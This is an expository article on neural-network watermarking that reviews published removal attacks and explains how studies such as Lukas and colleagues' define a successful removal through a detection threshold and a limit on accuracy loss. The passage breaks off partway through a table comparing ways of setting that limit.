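# The utility constraint on model thieves and what counts as successful watermark removal

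## Ownership marks in model weights and why a thief must keep the model useful

Model watermarking hides an identifying mark in a trained neural network so that its owner can later recognise a stolen copy. The mark gives the owner evidence of a theft but does not prevent it. A thief who suspects a mark may try to remove it, and since 2017 researchers have published many watermarking methods and many ways to remove the marks. Judging whether a removal has worked requires measuring both whether the mark survives and how useful the model remains, because a thief can always destroy the mark by ruining the model.

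A neural network consists of numbers called weights (or parameters) and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training usually starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them, over many passes through example data, until the outputs are close to the correct ones. The network's abilities are then stored in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights file has the model.

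A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Much of the research on watermarks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Test accuracy is the share of the test pictures, which the network did not see in training, that it labels correctly. A realistic test accuracy for a CIFAR-10 classifier is 94%. In *SoK*, a comparison of eleven marking schemes, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) attacked CIFAR-10 models that scored 94.20%. If someone replaces all the weights of such a classifier with random numbers, its accuracy falls to about 10%, the same as guessing.

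Language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, have no single score of this kind. Developers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They usually use several, because a model can be good at arithmetic and poor at law. Utility is the general term for how well a model does what its user wants.

Models are sometimes stolen or leaked. Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within days it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*). In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it came from an employee of one of the company's early customers. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright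 Protection for Large Language Models*, describe a milder case, in which a team slightly altered a publicly downloadable model and republished it without crediting its makers. Researchers tend to call all of these people thieves or adversaries, whether or not they broke the law.

### How an owner marks a model

One way is to write a message into the weights themselves. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the idea with a message of 256 bits. They chose one layer of an image classifier and averaged its filters, which left a list of 576 numbers, *w*. The owner's secret key is a table *X* of random numbers with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies each number in the list by the matching entry in row *j* and adds up the results:

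b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji w_i ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

To write the message, the owner adds a penalty to the training error, so that training minimises E₀(w) + λE_R(w). Here E₀ is the ordinary error on the pictures, E_R shrinks as the sums land on the correct side of zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Networks of this size have far more weights than their task requires, so many settings of the weights work about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards one that encodes the message. The marked network mislabelled 7.97% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and an unmarked one 8.04%. When an unmarked network was read with the same kind of key, about half the bits were wrong, as expected by chance.

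When Uchida and colleagues tried to embed the message in an already trained network without accounting for the network's task, they embedded every bit correctly only at settings that raised the network's error from 8.04% to 10.57% or more. Owners therefore face the problem of damaging utility before thieves do.

The other way to mark a model is to train it to give peculiar answers to secret inputs. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) took 100 abstract images unlike anything in the classifier's ten classes, labelled them at random (a swirl of colour was labelled "automobile", for example), and mixed them into the ordinary training data. The trained classifier reproduced all 100 labels, while an unmarked one matched 7%. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 93.81%, compared with 93.42% without the mark. The secret images are called a trigger set. Security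 researchers call the same mechanism a backdoor, which is usually planted by an attacker.

Marks for language models use the same two carriers, sometimes together. Liu, Shin and Wang mark mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each word fragment to a few of many sub-networks. A secret phrase in the prompt shifts the routing into a pattern that identifies the customer who received that copy. The shift also shows up in the probabilities of the next word.

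Papers on ownership marks use the terms "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, point out that one paper calls trained responses to secret prompts "instructional fingerprinting" and another calls the same mechanism "backdoor watermarking". They propose to keep "watermark" for a signal that the owner adds and "fingerprint" for a trait that the model already has. Xu and colleagues instead treat added marks as one kind of fingerprint, because recent papers already use the word that way. A reader who searches only for "watermark" will therefore miss a good part of the work on language models.

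### How an owner checks a suspect model

With white-box access, meaning access to the suspect model's weights, the owner can read the message directly from them. With black-box access, the owner can only send inputs to the model, typically through a paid online service, and see its outputs. This is enough to check a trigger set, but not to read a message that has no detectable effect on the model's behaviour.

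Researchers disagree about how often an owner will get the weights. Boenisch, in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2021), considers it unrealistic in many settings to assume that the owner will, since a thief who sells access to a model has no reason to reveal its weights. Liu, Shin and Wang expect owners to obtain them through court-ordered disclosure or by buying a leaked copy, and they use a white-box check as their main test. But an owner needs grounds for suspicion before any lawsuit, and those will usually have to come from querying the suspect model.

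Either check measures watermark accuracy, which is the share of the secret message or of the trigger labels that the suspect model reproduces. An unrelated network will match roughly half the bits of a message by chance, and roughly ten out of 100 random labels in a ten-class problem. The owner therefore needs a decision threshold well above those levels, and can claim the model only if the watermark accuracy reaches it.

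### What a thief can do about the mark

Lukas and colleagues sort removal attacks into three kinds by what the thief changes. They call the owner's marked model the source model and the model the thief ends up with the surrogate model.

A thief who holds the weights can modify them by fine-tuning, which trains the model further on data the thief has, or by pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. Honest users do both to adapt a model to a new task or fit it on a small device, so a mark that did not survive these changes would be of little use even if no one stole the model. In early tests, Uchida and colleagues zeroed the smallest 65% of the weights in the marked layer and could still read all 256 bits of the message correctly. At 80%, only two bits were wrong. These tests used generic changes, however. Lukas and colleagues later designed a modification against this specific scheme,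 and it removed the message.

A thief without the weights can train a copy by model extraction, which means sending the source model many inputs and training a new network to reproduce its answers. The copy's weights have no direct connection to the source model's weights, so there is no particular reason for a message written into the source weights to reappear in the copy. Marks that consist of trained responses may or may not carry over. *T2S* (2026) aims to make them carry over, assuming a thief who does not know the source model's architecture and can make only a limited number of queries.

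In experiments by Lukas and colleagues, copying a model by extraction generally took much longer than modifying it. Training an unmarked model from scratch on one graphics processor took about one hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million pictures in a thousand classes. The fastest form of extraction, which starts from a network already trained on other pictures, took about 40% of that time on CIFAR-10 and about 25% on ImageNet. The thief also needs around 5,000 unlabelled pictures for this method on CIFAR-10, and at least 20,000 to train a copy from scratch.

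The thief's remaining option is to leave the weights alone and alter the model's inputs or outputs. A thief who runs the stolen model as a service can blur, compress or add noise to every incoming picture, in the hope that a secret trigger no longer works. Boenisch describes a more selective method, in which the thief tries to detect likely trigger inputs and changes only the answers to those. In another method Boenisch describes, the thief steals models from several providers and has them vote, so that no single owner's trigger decides the answer. These methods don't remove a watermark from the weights, so an owner who obtained the weights could still read a message embedded in them. Filtering can also worsen the answers that paying customers receive.

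### Why removal needs a condition on usefulness

All three kinds of attack risk lowering the model's quality, which a thief normally wants to preserve. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) explains that the attacker "still requires the normal utility of the pirated model for profits". *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) makes the same assumption outside neural networks. It covers a kind of classifier that stores one long prototype vector per class, and its assumed adversary removes the mark "while retaining task utility".

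There is a logical reason, as well as a commercial one, to require that the thief keep the model useful. If a thief overwrites every weight in the 94% accurate classifier with a random number, about 128 of the 256 message bits and about ten of the 100 trigger labels will match. The owner's claim must then fail, because the decision threshold is meant to clear models unrelated to the source model, and a network of random numbers is such a model. This attack takes seconds, requires no knowledge of the scheme, and works against any mark an owner could honestly use, including marks not yet invented. If removing the mark were all that counted, no watermark could be robust. But the thief is left with a classifier that is right 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Adi and colleagues make the same point about setting all weights to zero, which would remove the mark completely "but also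 destroy the model".

Only a check that declares every model stolen can catch every theft no matter what the thief does to the weights. Lukas and colleagues note that such a check trivially satisfies their formal robustness requirement if that requirement stands alone. A robustness claim therefore also needs a rule against false accusations by the owner and a requirement that the thief's model stay useful.

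Requiring the model to stay useful is still not quite enough to define successful removal. A thief with enough data and computing power can train an accurate, unmarked model from scratch without using the stolen one. Adi and colleagues exclude this case by limiting the thief's computing time, while Lukas and colleagues leave time unlimited and restrict the labelled data. How much loss of usefulness a thief will accept also depends on how good a model the thief could get without stealing.

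At the other extreme, a study could allow no loss at all. The classifier labels 9,400 of its 10,000 test pictures correctly, so an attack that left it with 9,399 would count as a failure. Nearly any change to the weights changes a few answers, for better or worse. Scores differ by a few tenths of a point even without an attack. The three CIFAR-10 models of Adi and colleagues, one unmarked and two marked by slightly different methods, scored 93.42%, 93.65% and 93.81%. Using a different sample of 10,000 test pictures would by itself move a 94% score by about a quarter of a point. A few attacks would pass such a rule by luck, since further training sometimes improves a model slightly. Most would fail, and owners could call a mark robust because the thief's model scored 93.9% instead of 94%, a difference no buyer of a pirated classifier would notice.

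The literature mostly uses adjectives, not numbers, to describe how much accuracy a stolen model can lose. Adi and colleagues require the thief's model to be approximately as accurate as the original, and Lukas and colleagues say the attacker needs a "similar" test accuracy. Liu, Shin and Wang want any successful removal to leave the model "unusable". A model can fall between these standards. Suppose an attack removes the mark but lowers the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 85%. Few people would call those accuracies similar, so the thief has not clearly succeeded, but the model is hardly unusable and the owner can no longer prove that it was stolen. To settle such a case, a study has to choose a utility limit, the largest loss at which it still counts the removal as a success, because the definition of a watermark doesn't set one.

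## The two conditions a successful removal must meet

Lukas and colleagues set numerical thresholds for both conditions in their comparison of eleven watermarking schemes, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. They count an attack as successful if the surrogate model reproduces too little of the watermark for the owner to claim the model and has lost at most five percentage points of test accuracy.

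### What the test measures

Let acc(M, D) be the accuracy of model M on a test set D. The test compares an unmarked model M₀, the source model M̂ and the surrogate model M_S:

Embedding loss = acc(M₀, D) − acc(M̂, D)

Stealing loss = acc(M̂, D) − acc(M_S, D)

The embedding loss is the accuracy a model loses when its owner adds the watermark, and the stealing loss is the further accuracy lost when a thief removes it. The thief's surrogate model therefore falls short of an unmarked model by the sum of the two. The stealing loss is measured only from the marked model, so a larger embedding loss lowers the accuracy that the surrogate must reach. Embedding the mark lowers accuracy by about one percentage point in most of the schemes, but Deepsigns, which hides its message in the intermediate values that a network computes, lowered it by more than three points on ImageNet. A thief who loses another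 five points from that model ends up more than eight points below an unmarked one and still meets the utility condition.

Watermark accuracy compares the message m that the owner embedded with the message m′ that the owner's key extracts from the suspect model:

Watermark accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i δ(m_i, m′_i)

Here N is the length of the message, and δ is 1 where two bits agree and 0 where they differ. For a trigger set, 40 matching labels out of 100 give 0.40.

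### How many matches the owner needs

The papers that proposed the eleven schemes gave no method for setting the decision threshold θ, so Lukas and colleagues estimated it from unmarked models. For each scheme, they generated 100 secret keys, each for a 100-bit message, and tried every key on 30 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 20 ImageNet classifiers. They fitted a normal distribution to the number of bits that matched by chance and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it with a probability of 0.05.

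For simple schemes, the estimated thresholds agree with elementary probability. With a 100-bit message in Uchida and colleagues' scheme, an average of 50 bits match by chance, with a standard deviation of 5, so approximately 5% of chance results exceed 50 + 1.645 × 5 = 58.2 bits. The estimated thresholds were 0.5798 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5817 for ImageNet. For 100 random trigger labels in Adi and colleagues' scheme, with ten classes, the same calculation gives 10 + 1.645 × 3 = 14.9 labels, and the estimate was 0.1504. An owner with 100 trigger images can therefore claim a CIFAR-10 model that reproduces as few as 16 of the labels.

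Other schemes need a much higher threshold because unmarked models share some of the behaviour that the owner checks. Blackmarks encodes its message in adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a network mislabels them. Such pictures often fool other networks too, so the threshold is 0.6225 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8073 for ImageNet. Frontier Stitching has a related weakness. The owner trains the source model to label some adversarial examples correctly, but training an unrelated model to resist such pictures may also raise that model's watermark accuracy.

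The bell curve is inaccurate where chance matches are rare. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the estimated threshold for Adi and colleagues' scheme was 0.0066, so one matching label out of 100 is enough for a claim. But the probability that a model answering the triggers at random will match at least one label is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, which is nearly twice the intended rate of false claims.

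Even a 5% rate of false claims is high for an accusation of theft. An owner who checked 1,000 unrelated models would wrongly claim about 50 of them. Reducing the rate to one in a million would raise the threshold for a 100-bit message from about 58 matching bits to about 74. This would protect honest developers but also help thieves, since a surrogate that still matches 65 bits would be detected only at the lower threshold. Whether a watermark counts as robust therefore depends on the rate of false claims allowed in a study as well as the utility limit.

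Because the thresholds vary so much, Lukas and colleagues rescale watermark accuracy in their graphs. With a threshold of θ, a watermark accuracy x becomes 1 − 0.5(1 − x)/(1 − θ), or zero if that is negative. A value of 0.5 marks the threshold for every scheme, and 1 is a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, a plotted value of 0.75 means that about 79 of 100 message bits match in Uchida and colleagues' scheme, but about 58 of 100 trigger labels match in Adi and colleagues'.

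### The five-point rule applied to two models

Once θ is fixed, a removal succeeds if

watermark accuracy of M_S < θ, and acc(M̂, D) − acc(M_S, D) ≤ 5 percentage points.

The CIFAR-10 source models in the study scored 94.20%, so a surrogate needs at least 89.20%. The ImageNet source models scored 75.48%, so a surrogate needs at least 70.48%.

Suppose the owner of the CIFAR-10 model used 100 trigger images. A surrogate that scores 91% and reproduces 12 of the secret labels counts as a successful removal. The attack fails if the surrogate reproduces 40 labels instead, because the owner can still claim the model, or if it scores 88% instead, because a loss of 6.2 points is too large. The same rule applies to the doubtful case at the end of the last section, where an attack removes the mark but cuts accuracy to 85%. That is a loss of 9.2 points, so the mark counts as having survived the attack,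 even though the owner can no longer detect it.

A five-point drop in accuracy increases errors proportionally more for the CIFAR-10 model than for the ImageNet model. Out of 10,000 pictures, the CIFAR-10 source model mislabels 580 and a surrogate at the accuracy floor mislabels 1,080, an increase of 86%. For ImageNet, errors rise from 2,452 to 2,952, an increase of 20%.

### The payoff and the cliff at the limit

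Marking schemes and attacks have adjustable settings, such as the strength of the embedding penalty or the share of weights to prune. A badly chosen setting can make a good scheme look weak. To avoid this, Lukas and colleagues treat the choice of settings as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. The thief's payoff for attack setting *a* against mark setting *d* is

V(a, d) = test accuracy of the surrogate if the removal succeeds, and 0 if it fails.

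The owner picks the setting d that minimizes the thief's best payoff over all attacks a, min_d max_a V(a, d). A scheme is robust if some setting gives every attack a payoff of zero. The following invented figures for a 94.20% classifier illustrate this.

| | Weak mark | Strong mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mild attack | Mark removed, accuracy 93.5%: payoff 93.5 | Mark survives: payoff 0 |
| Harsh attack | Mark removed, accuracy 90.0%: payoff 90.0 | Mark removed, accuracy 89.3%: payoff 89.3 |

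The thief's best payoff is 93.5 against the weak mark and 89.3 against the strong one, so the owner chooses the strong mark. The thief answers with the harsh attack, and the scheme is not robust. If the harsh attack instead left the strongly marked model with 89.1% accuracy, the stealing loss would be 5.1 points and the payoff would drop to zero. The strong mark would then defeat both attacks, so a change of 0.2 points in one cell would make the scheme count as robust.

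Lukas and colleagues call the solution a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing only its own setting. The solution to this example is an equilibrium, but the calculation does not guarantee one in every game. When the solution is not an equilibrium, it favours the thief, who in effect sees the owner's setting before choosing an attack.

The payoff drops sharply at the limit. A CIFAR-10 surrogate that labels 8,920 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly has a payoff of 89.20, while one that labels 8,919 correctly has a payoff of zero. From the source model's score down to the limit, a difference of 500 pictures, the payoff falls by only five points. The sampling error of a test score near 89% is about 0.3 points, or 30 pictures, so two surrogates just on opposite sides of the limit may well perform equally on new pictures.

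A payoff of zero also poorly describes what the thief has just below the limit. The surrogate at 89.19% gets the same payoff as a network with random weights or an attack that left the whole mark in place, even though it gives the thief an unmarked classifier that is right almost nine times out of ten. The payoff also ignores the resources the thief uses, so a removal that takes minutes gets the same payoff as an equally accurate one that takes days.

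*An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assigns costs and utilities to both players in a game and derives the best amount of pruning for a thief who does not know the secret mark. In a game of this type, the thief can weigh lost accuracy, among other costs, against the chance of escaping detection, without a fixed cut-off for acceptable accuracy loss.

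### The formal security game has no accuracy condition

Lukas and colleagues refer to a security game as the formal version of their success criterion. It has five steps:

1. Someone trains two accurate, unmarked models, M and M₀, and sends M to the owner.
2. The owner embeds the mark in M, which gives the source model M̂.
3. The thief turns M̂ into a surrogate, M₁.
4. A random draw picks M₀ or M₁ and sends it to the owner, who does not know which it is.
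5. The owner runs the ownership check. The thief wins if the check identifies the model correctly with a probability of at most 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small tolerance.

The random draw tests for missed thefts and false accusations at once, so an owner whose check called every model stolen would lose.

But the accuracy of M₁ does not appear in any step of the game, and "well-trained" applies only to the two models at the start. The requirement that the surrogate be well-trained is in the prose just before the game, and the five-point figure is in a later section on measurements.

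Read literally, the game therefore lets a thief win with random weights. At the study's threshold, the owner's check wrongly flags an unmarked model as marked 5% of the time, and it should flag random weights about as often. The check is then right with a probability of ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.5, so the thief wins.

This gap does not affect the experiments, because Lukas and colleagues applied the five-point rule to the surrogates they tested. But anyone who wants to prove that a scheme is robust would first have to add a limit on acc(M̂, D) − acc(M₁, D) to the last step. The gap also makes the utility limit a measurement convention, so another study can adopt the same game with a limit of two or ten points and still claim to use the same definition.

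The original paper's informal definition of robustness also left out accuracy. It required only that a thief be unable to derive surrogates without the mark. Lukas (2024) revises the study in a doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, and adds the word "accurate" to the definition, so that the thief must be unable to derive accurate surrogates without the mark.

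### Definitions that require both conditions

Adi and colleagues had already written usefulness into the winning rule of their own game. They call the property it tests unremovability. If f(x) is the true label of input x, M the model before marking and M̃ the thief's model, the thief wins if

Pr[M̃(x) = f(x)] ≈ Pr[M(x) = f(x)], and the owner's check of M̃ fails.

A thief cannot win this game with a model with random weights. But the definition sets no numerical tolerance for "≈", and it compares the thief's model with the unmarked model M, whereas Lukas and colleagues measure utility loss relative to the marked model.

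The two groups also disagree about when a mark is gone. In Adi and colleagues' construction, the owner can claim a model only if its error rate on the trigger set is no higher than the error rate ε allowed on ordinary inputs. If ε is about 6%, as for their marked CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 94 of the 100 trigger labels must match. A thief can defeat this check by changing seven labels, but would have to change at least 85 under Lukas and colleagues' threshold. A surrogate that reproduces 50 labels would count as clean under the first rule but marked under the second. The lower threshold is more sensible, since an unrelated ten-class model has practically no chance of matching 50 random labels out of 100.

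*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines a harder task for thieves, called full removal. The model must stay about as accurate as the unmarked one, and it may match the trigger labels only slightly more often than random labelling would. With ten classes, 100 triggers and a tolerance of 6%, that allows 16 matches. Lukas and Kerschbaum worked on both this paper and the later comparison, whose estimated threshold allows 15.

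*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) sets a much stricter condition on utility and a looser one on watermark removal. The thief's network must give exactly the same output as the source model on every input in a specified region of real data, but it needs to change the answer to only one of the owner's secret inputs. A thief whose network corrects even one of the source model's mistakes in that region fails the utility condition. The definition also caps the number of nodes in the new network.

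Robustness is hard to establish under this version because an owner who wants to show that a mark is irremovable must rule out every network within the size limit, while testing one attack shows only that one candidate failed. The same is true of experiments on image classifiers. Lukas and colleagues surveyed 29 attacks, but even if all of them had failed against a scheme, another might still remove the mark, and one successful removal is enough to break the scheme.

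### Whether to limit the thief's computing time

Adi and colleagues include a third condition in their definition, a time limit that they use to exclude training from scratch. The definition covers every thief whose algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Cryptographers commonly use polynomial time as a standard of feasible computation.

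Limiting the thief to polynomial time is not enough. In the same paper, ordinary training also runs in polynomial time, and the thief can request the true label of any input during the game. The thief could therefore ignore the stolen model, train a new one and win. Adi and colleagues exclude this only in the proof, where they assume that the thief has much less time than it takes to train an accurate model.

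Adi and colleagues' proof depends on a property of the backdoor that they call persistency. Suppose an algorithm can strip the backdoor from a marked model in a certain time and keep the model accurate. Persistency means that the algorithm could also turn any other model, however bad, into an accurate one in the same time. Removing the mark while keeping the model accurate therefore takes at least as long as training an accurate model. The theorem assumes persistency without showing that any real network has it. In their fine-tuning experiments, Adi and colleagues gave the thief as many training examples and as many passes through them as the owner had used, which is more time than the proof allows.

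Shafieinejad and colleagues object that a thief may be short of data rather than time. One of their attacks trains a fresh model on the stolen model's answers. It takes about as long as ordinary training but needs no true labels. They argue that this still saves the thief a great deal of work, citing a 2016 survey in which data scientists reported spending around 80% of their time preparing data. The attack does not contradict Adi and colleagues' theorem, which covers only much faster attacks, but it shows that the theorem leaves out a plausible kind of thief.

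Lukas and colleagues set no time limit because they doubt that a lack of hardware would stop a motivated thief, since renting enough for their experiments was cheap. They also point out that no theory guarantees that removing a watermark is computationally hard. They report an attack's runtime as a share of the time needed to train an unmarked model, and call it fast below 25%, medium up to 75% and slow above that. Runtime doesn't affect the success rule or the payoff, so an attack can succeed even if it takes longer than training from scratch.

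The study limits the thief's data instead. A thief who modifies the source model gets a third of the training pictures, and true labels for at most that third. A thief who copies the model by extraction gets all the pictures but none of the true labels.

The choice between a time limit and a data limit matters most for marks that only slow attacks can remove. Such a mark counts as robust if removal must take much less time than training, but as broken if the only limit is on labeled data. The choice made no difference for Adi and colleagues' own scheme on CIFAR-10, because the fastest successful attack that Lukas and colleagues found took negligible time.

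*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* combines all these restrictions into a single attack budget made up of lost utility, training required, access to data and knowledge of the watermark. It assumes a thief who does not know how the scheme works. The thief in Adi and colleagues' game knows the algorithm, and Lukas and colleagues' thief knows the scheme but not its settings. If lost utility is only one part of the budget, a thief might accept a larger loss from an attack that needs little data or training, which a fixed limit of five points would rule out.

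## How studies have set the acceptable loss

Studies of image classifiers have no common limit on utility loss. Some report how much accuracy the model lost in an attack and leave readers to judge it, while others describe an acceptable loss in words or set a number. The numbers differ in their units and in which model they use as the baseline, so a limit of "10%" may mean different things in two papers.

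### Early attack papers reported the loss without a limit

Shafieinejad and colleagues set no limit on accuracy loss in their definition of full removal, but they report how much their attacks caused. Training a copy on the stolen model's outputs lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by 2.4 to 3.7% on CIFAR-10, and by 1.2% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in a hundred classes. They consider these results close to the watermarked model's accuracy.

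Their other attack modifies the stolen weights to remove the mark, then keeps training the model until its test accuracy is within a small tolerance of the marked model's. The acceptable loss is therefore part of the stopping rule, and the main result is how long the attack takes. On CIFAR-10 it took 20 to 33 minutes, compared with 112 to 178 minutes to train the marked model. A real thief with some labelled pictures could also measure accuracy and keep training until satisfied. The loss reported for such an attack partly reflects how long the experimenters chose to keep training.

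*Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) also reports accuracy before and after removal without setting a fixed limit on the loss. The attack resets the parts of the network that respond to suspected triggers, then retrains the model on a few clean images. With 0.6% of the original training data, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points on MNIST and 2.6 to 4.9 on CIFAR-10. Adi and colleagues' watermark was harder to remove. The attack needed 10.8% of the data and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the owner had added the watermark to a finished model, or 7.1 points when the owner had trained it in from the start.

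For comparison, Aiken and colleagues list results from an earlier pruning test by the inventors of one of the schemes. Zeroing 90% of the weights reduced watermark accuracy on a set of unrelated trigger pictures from 99.86% to 10.93%, below the 52% that an unmarked network could reach by chance. It also reduced test accuracy from 78.12% to 62.15%. Without a utility limit, an attacker can present this result as a successful removal, and an owner can present it as evidence that a thief can remove the mark only by damaging the model.

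### DAWN's removals were either cheap or ruinous

Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) say in *DAWN* which damaged models they consider useful. Their scheme protects a model that customers can only query. The service deliberately gives wrong answers to fewer than 0.5% of each customer's queries, and a thief who trains a copy on the answers also trains the mark into it. The owner's model carries no mark. They require that a thief be unable to remove the mark without making the copy "unusable".

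To test this, Szyller and colleagues had the thief make a copy of the copy, using new inputs. The first copy does not falsify its answers, so the second learns little of the watermark. Watermark accuracy fell to between 3% and 18%, far below the 50% that the owner needs to claim ownership in this study. When the thief retrained the first copy instead, it fell to between 4% and 23%.

The loss of accuracy depended on the thief's data. When the thief had a large supply of real photographs, the stolen model was 1 to 10 points less accurate than the owner's, and Szyller and colleagues concede that these removals preserve the model's utility. When the thief had few real photographs and relied mostly on synthetic images, the gap was 35 to 62 points. They call these models too inaccurate to be useful, since most had less than half the accuracy of the original. None of the twelve removals lowered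 accuracy by between 10 and 35 points, so any limit in that range would count the same removals as successful.

Other results in the study are harder to classify. In one test, the thief trained a copy of a traffic-sign classifier with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The copy matched only 25% of the trigger labels and reached 79% test accuracy, compared with 91.7% for the owner's model. Szyller and colleagues count this among the cases that preserve high test accuracy, although the loss is over 12 points. They also conclude that pruning removes the mark only by making the model useless. In their figures, however, zeroing half the weights of a larger traffic-sign model reduced watermark accuracy to 33%, too low for a claim at the 50% level, while test accuracy fell only from 97.72% to 97.41%.

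### Two studies with a figure of 90%

*ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets a numerical limit on the acceptable loss. Its scheme uses trigger pictures that look like random noise. The owner computes each picture from its neighbour with a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to run forwards and practically impossible to reverse, and takes the labels from a digital signature. The study tested this scheme and four others on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against 16 attacks that try to remove the mark and one that forges a rival mark to dispute ownership.

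Choi and colleagues count an attack as successful if the surrogate model keeps at least 90% of the marked model's test accuracy and its watermark accuracy falls below the decision threshold. The threshold is set so that a random guess at the key has a 0.01 probability of passing. They use the same three groups of attacks as Lukas and colleagues, but define the acceptable loss as a share of the original accuracy instead of limiting it to five percentage points. They give no reason for choosing 90%.

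The paper's marked models scored 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and 68.3% on CIFAR-100, so a surrogate needs at least 90% of those scores, or 82.35% and 61.47%. But the paper also describes the limit as an "accuracy drop threshold of 0.1", which could mean ten percentage points. That would lower the floors to 81.5% and 58.3%, a difference of under one point for CIFAR-10 but more than three for CIFAR-100.

The only attack that succeeded against ChainMarks was transfer learning, in which the thief starts the surrogate from a network trained on other pictures. The probability of the surrogate matching at least as many of the owner's labels by chance was 0.012 on CIFAR-10 and 0.035 on CIFAR-100. Both values are slightly above the required 0.01, and an owner who accepted the 5% rate of false claims used by Lukas and colleagues could have claimed both models. The attack's success therefore depended on the watermark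 threshold, and a different utility limit could have changed the result only if it was strict enough to rule out the surrogates.

For most other attacks, readers cannot tell which condition decided the verdict, because Choi and colleagues mark each attack as a success or a failure and give accuracies only as averages. After attacks on ChainMarks, test accuracy averaged 78% for CIFAR-10, or 85% of the marked model's accuracy, so at least one attack must have missed the utility limit. For CIFAR-100 it averaged 68%, almost the same as before the attacks. The CIFAR-100 figures don't support Choi and colleagues' conclusion that thieves cannot weaken the mark much without a significant loss of utility. Watermark accuracy there fell from 100% to 34% on average with hardly any loss of test accuracy. The mark usually survived because 34 matches out of 100 are still far more than chance.

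*Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the same figure, but as a result rather than a limit set in advance. Its attack reconstructs likely trigger inputs from the stolen weights and trains the model to forget them. The attack removed ten different watermarks while keeping at least 90% of the stolen model's utility, using less than 2% of the training data. For five of the ten schemes, it could work with no data. Lu and colleagues describe the loss from heavy pruning as "unacceptable" and expect a robust mark to lower utility "dramatically" when a thief removes it. Because the 90% is only the lowest utility the attack kept, readers can't tell from it whether a removal that kept 89% would have been a failure.

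Some recent work still describes the acceptable loss in words rather than numbers. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mark that a thief's copy should learn along with the model's ordinary task, because the trigger pictures combine features from several ordinary classes. In its threat model, the thief can train a copy with "near-original performance", but the paper gives no number for "near".

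| Study | Year | Task | Acceptable loss | Unit | Baseline | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 2018 | Image classifiers, including CIFAR-10 | Accuracy approximately equal | No number | Unmarked model | No number to justify |
| Szyller and colleagues | 2019 | Digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10, Caltech-256 | Losses of 1–10 points called useful, 35–62 useless | Percentage points, no fixed limit | Owner's model, which carries no mark | Most "useless" models have less than half the original accuracy |
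| Shafieinejad and colleagues | 2019 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy approximately equal | No number | Unmarked model in the formal game, marked model in the results | No number to justify |
| Aiken and colleagues | 2020 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy reported before and after | No fixed limit | Marked model | No number to justify |
| Lukas and colleagues | 2021 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | At most 5 points | Absolute | Marked model | Measurement convention |
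| Lu and colleagues | 2023 | Three benchmark datasets | At least 90% of utility kept | Relative | Stolen marked model | Reported as a result |
| Choi and colleagues | 2025 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | At least 90% of accuracy kept | Relative | Marked model | None |
| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | Four image datasets, including ImageNet | "Near-original performance" | No number | Owner's model | No number to justify |

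### Percentage points, shares and errors

An absolute limit subtracts a fixed number of points from the source model's accuracy. A relative limit allows the loss of a fixed share of it. A study could also limit how much the number of errors may grow, which none of the limits in the table does. If A is the source model's accuracy as a fraction, the three kinds of limit convert into each other as follows:

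- An absolute limit d allows a loss of d and multiplies errors by up to 1 + d/(1 − A).
- A relative limit r allows a loss of rA and multiplies errors by up to 1 + rA/(1 − A).
- A limit that lets errors grow to k times their original number allows a loss of (k − 1)(1 − A).

The source models of Lukas and colleagues, with 5.8% errors on CIFAR-10 and 24.5% on ImageNet, show how far apart the results can be.

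| Limit | CIFAR-10 model, 94.20% accurate | ImageNet model, 75.48% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Loses 5.0 points, errors rise to 10.8% (1.9 times) | Loses 5.0 points, errors rise to 29.5% (1.2 times) |
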